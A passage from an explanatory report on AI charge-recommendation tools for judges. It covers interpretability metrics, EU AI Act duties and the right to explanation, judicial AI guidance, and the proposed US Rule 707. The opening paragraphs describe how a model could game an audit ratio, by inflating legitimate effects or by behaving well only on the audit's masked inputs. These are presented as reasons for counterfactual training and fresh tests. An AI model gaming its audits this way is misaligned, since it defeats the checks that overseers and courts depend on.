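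A model could also raise the ratio by strengthening its legitimate effects. If these total 4 and the illegitimate effects total 6, the ratio is 40%. Raising the legitimate total to 14 increases the ratio to 70%, although the illegitimate effects are unchanged. If the strongest effect also grows, the threshold for counting an effect as salient rises too, and some illegitimate effects may no longer be counted.

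In an audit, 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs contain masked phrases, so a model could also learn to respond well to the baseline values that mark a hidden phrase while behaving differently on ordinary text.

Counterfactual training is the better repair to try first because it changes the model's answers on ordinary text and lets the developer keep the ratio out of training as a separate check. The final test should still use new cases and new kinds of irrelevant facts, written by people who did not work on the training data. If a developer rewards the ratio during training, an improvement in the ratio alone is weak evidence of better legal judgment.

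### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems in the areas listed in its Annex III. One of these is the administration of justice, as AlgoSoc notes in an article on the right to an explanation. The annex covers systems that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, so a tool that recommends a charge to a judge would normally count as high-risk.

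A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider must document its assessment of the risk before putting the system into use. The exemption would be hard to justify for a tool that could influence a criminal conviction.

The main duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation, the reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Once the duties apply, a system must be transparent enough for the court to interpret its output, and the people overseeing it must be able to override it. This requires usable information about the system's abilities and limits, which tests like those in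 the table could supply.

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation of a decision that relies on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles the person to learn "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements.

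The starting date of this right is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which is not listed in the postponement, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A defendant who invoked the right today could therefore face the argument that no system yet qualifies.

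The right also has exceptions. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, according to the clauses reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy.

To comply, a court would probably have to tell the defendant that the judge saw a recommendation, how it affected the decision, and what the main grounds were. Article 86 does not require a list of interactions or an account of the model's activations. But if the court also says that the model relied on Andy's bite, it needs evidence for that, and a reasoning trace alone would be weak.

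Guidance for judges on using AI mostly concerns their responsibility for their own work. Illinois has allowed judges to use AI since January 2025, provided they remain responsible for their decisions. The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales also makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis. Under both, the judge's own reasoning is the explanation that matters.

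More detailed rules may follow in Illinois. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee that will develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in the state's courts.

US rules of evidence apply when a party presents a model's output at trial. Federal Rule 702 requires experts to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. The rules leave a gap when the witness is not an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

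The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version revised in May, a party offering AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the court how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

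The committee's draft note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can still show reliability by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate. The note also tells courts to consider whether the validation cases resembled the current one, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system.

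The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and suggests that an opponent could instead point to inconsistencies in its output. Swap tests could reveal such inconsistencies. A lawyer who showed that a model's conclusion changed with the victim's occupation would give the jury a concrete reason to doubt it.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee decided to consult technology experts before seeking more public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Even if they adopted the rule, it would not cover a charge recommendation that only the judge sees, because it applies to evidence a party presents at trial.
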